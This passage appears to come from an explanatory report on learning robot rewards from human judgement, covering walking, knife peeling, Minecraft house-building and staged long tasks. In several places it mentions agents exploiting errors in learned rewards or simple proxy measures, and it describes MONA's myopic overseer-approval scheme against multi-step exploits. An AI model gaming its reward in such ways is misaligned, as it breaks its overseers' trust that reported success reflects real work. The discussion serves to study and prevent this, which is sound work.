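A program can measure how fast a robot walks and how often it falls, but those numbers don't fully describe a good walk. In the PEBBLE study, for example, a robot walked on one leg. People can judge the other qualities of a walk by comparing clips. For repetitive movements like walking, comparing clips works better than scoring progress.

It is less clear whether people agree about what a good walk looks like. The viewers in the DAPPER study matched a robot's posture to a reference video rather than choosing the walk they liked. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of computer-generated 3D objects and scenes, choosing one of the two or a tie. All three gave different answers on only three pairs, whereas random answers would have produced about 33 such pairs. This is encouraging, but it shows only that at least two of the three people agreed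 on each of the other pairs, which is a low standard of agreement.

Viewers also can't see the forces in a robot's joints, and a graceful walk might wear out its motors. Developers should therefore keep the programmed measurements of speed, falls and force, and use people's comparisons to judge style.

### Peeling with a knife

Peeling fruit and vegetables meets most of the conditions. Anyone can recognise a long, thin peel, but producing one requires delicate control of a blade on a curved, slippery surface. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel using a knife, two wrist cameras and a force sensor.

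An operator first demonstrated single strokes by remote control, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, and the robot learned to imitate them. One expert then judged the recordings in two ways. For each half-second, the expert chose one of six thickness labels, such as "nominal" or "excessive". For each whole peel, the expert gave a grade from 0 to 9, where 4 meant short and thick and 9 meant long and thin. Lookup tables turned both judgements into scores between 0 and 1, which the researchers combined at every step:

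reward = α × thickness score + (1 − α) × whole-peel score

The weight on the thickness score, α, is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. When an apple peel is slightly thick at some moment, the thickness score for that moment is 0.8. The combined score is then 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.83 if the whole peel has the top grade, and 0.74 if it is short and thick. If the thickness score is below 0.1, the whole-peel score doesn't count, so a good peel can't make up for a moment when the knife cut far too deep.

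A small network learned to predict this reward from the images, forces and actions. On recordings it had not trained on, it ranked over 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert. The researchers then kept the imitation policy fixed and trained a second network to add a correction to each of its actions. This network learned to match the difference between the operator's action and the policy's, with each moment weighted in proportion to exp(β × reward), where the constant β sets how strongly training favours high-reward moments. The robot did not practise by trial and error during this stage, so it had little chance to learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

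| Training | Apples: success, average grade | Potatoes: success, average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60%, 3.8 | 80%, 5.9 |
| Corrected using both judgements | 100%, 7.1 | 100%, 7.3 |
| Corrected using thickness only | 40%, 3.8 | 60%, 4.0 |
| Corrected using whole-peel grade only | 0%, 1.4 | 60%, 4.4 |
| Both judgements, no imitation policy to start from | 0%, 0.4 | 0%, 0.0 |

Each result comes from only five trials, so the gain in success is two more apples and one more potato. The grades are better evidence, because success only means a grade above 3. The average grade for apples nearly doubled. The last row supports the condition that the agent should already be competent, since the same judgements that improved a working policy could not produce one from scratch.

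Lin and colleagues argue that thickness has a clear geometric definition, but that smoothness, continuity and defects depend on human perception. A programmed reward that measured only thickness would probably have failed, since correcting the policy for thickness alone did no better than imitation. But the descriptions of the grades mostly refer to length and thickness, and a good vision system might be able to measure both, so a reward programmed on those measurements might have done as well as human judgement. With human judgement, the researchers didn't have to build such a system or decide in advance how heavily to penalise each defect.

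The study doesn't measure whether judges agree, because one expert supplied all the training labels. Another cook might prefer a thicker peel that leaves no skin behind.

### Building a house in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used tasks chosen because nobody could easily write a reward for them. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes four tasks, in which agents had to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen animals in a village, and build a village house. The house had to match the village's style without necessarily copying an existing building, and the agent was not to harm the village. Style is much harder for a program to measure than the number of blocks. *LMBuild* (2026), a later test of AI-designed structures, similarly notes that scoring structures on symmetry or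 number of parts would impose assumptions about what looks good.

Teams could use any method. People watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better agent. The organisers turned these choices into ratings.

None of the winning agents in 2021 depended on a reward learned from human comparisons. The winning team combined hand-written scripts with navigation learned by imitation and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images. The runner-up used imitation alone. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model, but ran short of time and used rules in place of human judges. The rules ranked clips of people above clips of agents, trained agents above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy, but evidently it could tell people from clumsy agents without learning what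 makes a good waterfall. It didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation.

In 2022, teams could start from a model that could already move around Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that the winning team, GoUp, again combined scripts, object detectors and imitation. The second team's agent searched the human demonstrations for the situation most like its current one and copied what the person had done, and the third team improved on behavioural cloning. Two other teams pursued rewards learned from preferences. Their average ratings were −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the −0.32 of the organisers' behavioural clone. GoUp scored 0.73, and the two human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43.

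Learned rewards therefore didn't help in either competition, but neither was a good test of them. The 2022 rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the competition's judges took 273 hours to make 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each. At that rate, ten hours would give about 28 comparisons per task. Shorter clips and fewer questions would allow more comparisons, but the 2017 Atari agents learned from 5,500 per game.

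The agents were also too weak to compare easily, and a reward model learns little about what makes a good house from comparing two agents that both failed to build one. In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw. In 2022, different judges called a draw in 44% of comparisons on the house task and 28% on the cave task.

Human comparison was more useful for evaluation. Judges answered several questions about each pair of videos, and their answers showed that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. A yes-or-no check for a waterfall would not have revealed these differences. *BEDD* also suggests monitoring simple measures such as the number of mouse clicks, which roughly tracks the number of blocks placed, but warns that agents could easily exploit these measures if they were used as rewards.

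A team could now get many more judgements from a model than from people. In *BrickBench* (2026), where agents build with toy bricks, a VLM's ranking of the agents agreed with the judgements of 102 people on 34 of 36 pairs. Individual creations are harder to judge. In *BlenderWorld*, GPT-5.6-terra agreed with the human majority on 83% of all pairs but on only 69% of pairs with similar scores. Training needs good judgements of similar attempts, because an agent usually improves in small steps.

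### When a step back looks like failure

The playhouse study warns that its marks could make agents short-sighted, because raters may concentrate on what has just happened. An agent might then avoid an action that raters often mark as a mistake, even if it is the only way to reach the goal. When folding a towel in *ARM* (2026), for example, the robot has to make an adjustment that temporarily takes the towel further from its intended rectangular shape.

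Suppose the adjustment lowers the utility from 1.0 to 0.4, and the finished fold raises it to 2.0. The rewards are −0.6 and +1.6, so the adjustment is worthwhile overall. But the playhouse agents discounted rewards by 4% per step, which means that a gain *k* steps later is worth

1.6 × 0.96ᵏ

The discounted reward falls below 0.6 after 24 steps, or about 6.4 seconds at the playhouse agent's speed. If the fold takes longer and earns no credit on the way, the agent does better by leaving the towel alone. The raters may have judged every moment correctly and still trained a short-sighted agent. Discounting future reward less would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if raters failed to recognise the eventual progress.

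*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that people already judge an unfinished attempt by where it seems to be heading. Someone who knows how to fold towels probably wouldn't mark an adjustment partway through as a mistake, but they might reject a good method they had never seen before.

Raters can also watch how a task ends before they score the earlier steps. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested this with a model as the judge. In a mug-heating task, opening the microwave scored 0.18 when the judge had seen only the immediate result of that step. The score rose to 0.66 once the judge saw the mug being heated, and to 0.76 with the whole recording. People would probably gain less, since they already know that microwaves heat things. Watching the ending first also takes longer and rules out live feedback.

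Judging only whole episodes avoids the problem of misleading moments, but gives the algorithm less information about which actions mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges this drawback of comparing full executions. The peeling robot also did badly when its only reward was the grade for the whole peel.

Judging by stages is a compromise. *Grana* (2026) describes a robot that lost a screw partway through a nine-stage task, then spent 19 seconds on other movements, including carrying a drill to the empty hole and back. The robot kept its credit for six completed stages but earned none for those movements. Its credit began to rise again only when it returned to inserting the screw, and reached seven stages when the screw was in.

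However, somebody has to define the stages. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) criticises manual splitting as subjective and poor at measuring setbacks. *ProgressFlip* (2026) instead learns about failures and recoveries from the moments when a human operator takes over, which requires an operator but no extra annotation.

*MONA* (2025) instead keeps the agent deliberately short-sighted. It rewards the agent for each step alone, and that reward includes an overseer's approval, based on where the step is likely to lead. The agent then has little incentive to set up an exploit that would earn reward many steps later. In the study's experiments, this could work even when the overseer's predictions were quite inaccurate. However, the agent can't learn to accept a temporary setback for a later benefit unless the overseer recognises that benefit.

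For most long robot tasks, the best option is probably to watch the whole recording and then judge each natural stage. This takes more viewing time, but that is a small problem compared with teaching a robot to avoid necessary steps.

### Choosing a form of judgement

These recommendations assume that the agent can already make a reasonable attempt. If it can't, demonstrations should come first.

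| Type of task | Best form of judgement | Main risk | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving named objects | Success label with written criteria | The judge overlooks a wrong object or place | Programmed check, if object positions are known |
| Tight insertion and assembly | Success label from someone who tests the fit | The camera can't show contact or force | Programmed check using force or touch sensors |
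| Pouring | Yes or no on whether the spill matters | Small spills go unnoticed | Scales for the amount |
| Peeling, folding and other skilled handwork | Grades, or comparisons on separate criteria | The robot learns one person's taste | More demonstrations by experts |
| Walking and style of movement | Comparisons of short clips | A good-looking movement strains the robot | Programmed measures of speed, falls and force |
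| Long tasks with several stages | Marks or stage labels, made after watching the ending | The agent avoids necessary steps back | Live correction |
| Building and design | Comparisons on several named criteria | Weak agents produce mostly draws | Demonstrations, with scripts for routine parts |
| Answering factual questions | Success label after the judge has checked the fact | Confident wrong answers earn approval | Programmed check against a reliable record |
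| Using a computer | Success label from a judge who can inspect the machine | Side effects don't appear on the last screen | Script that checks the final state |
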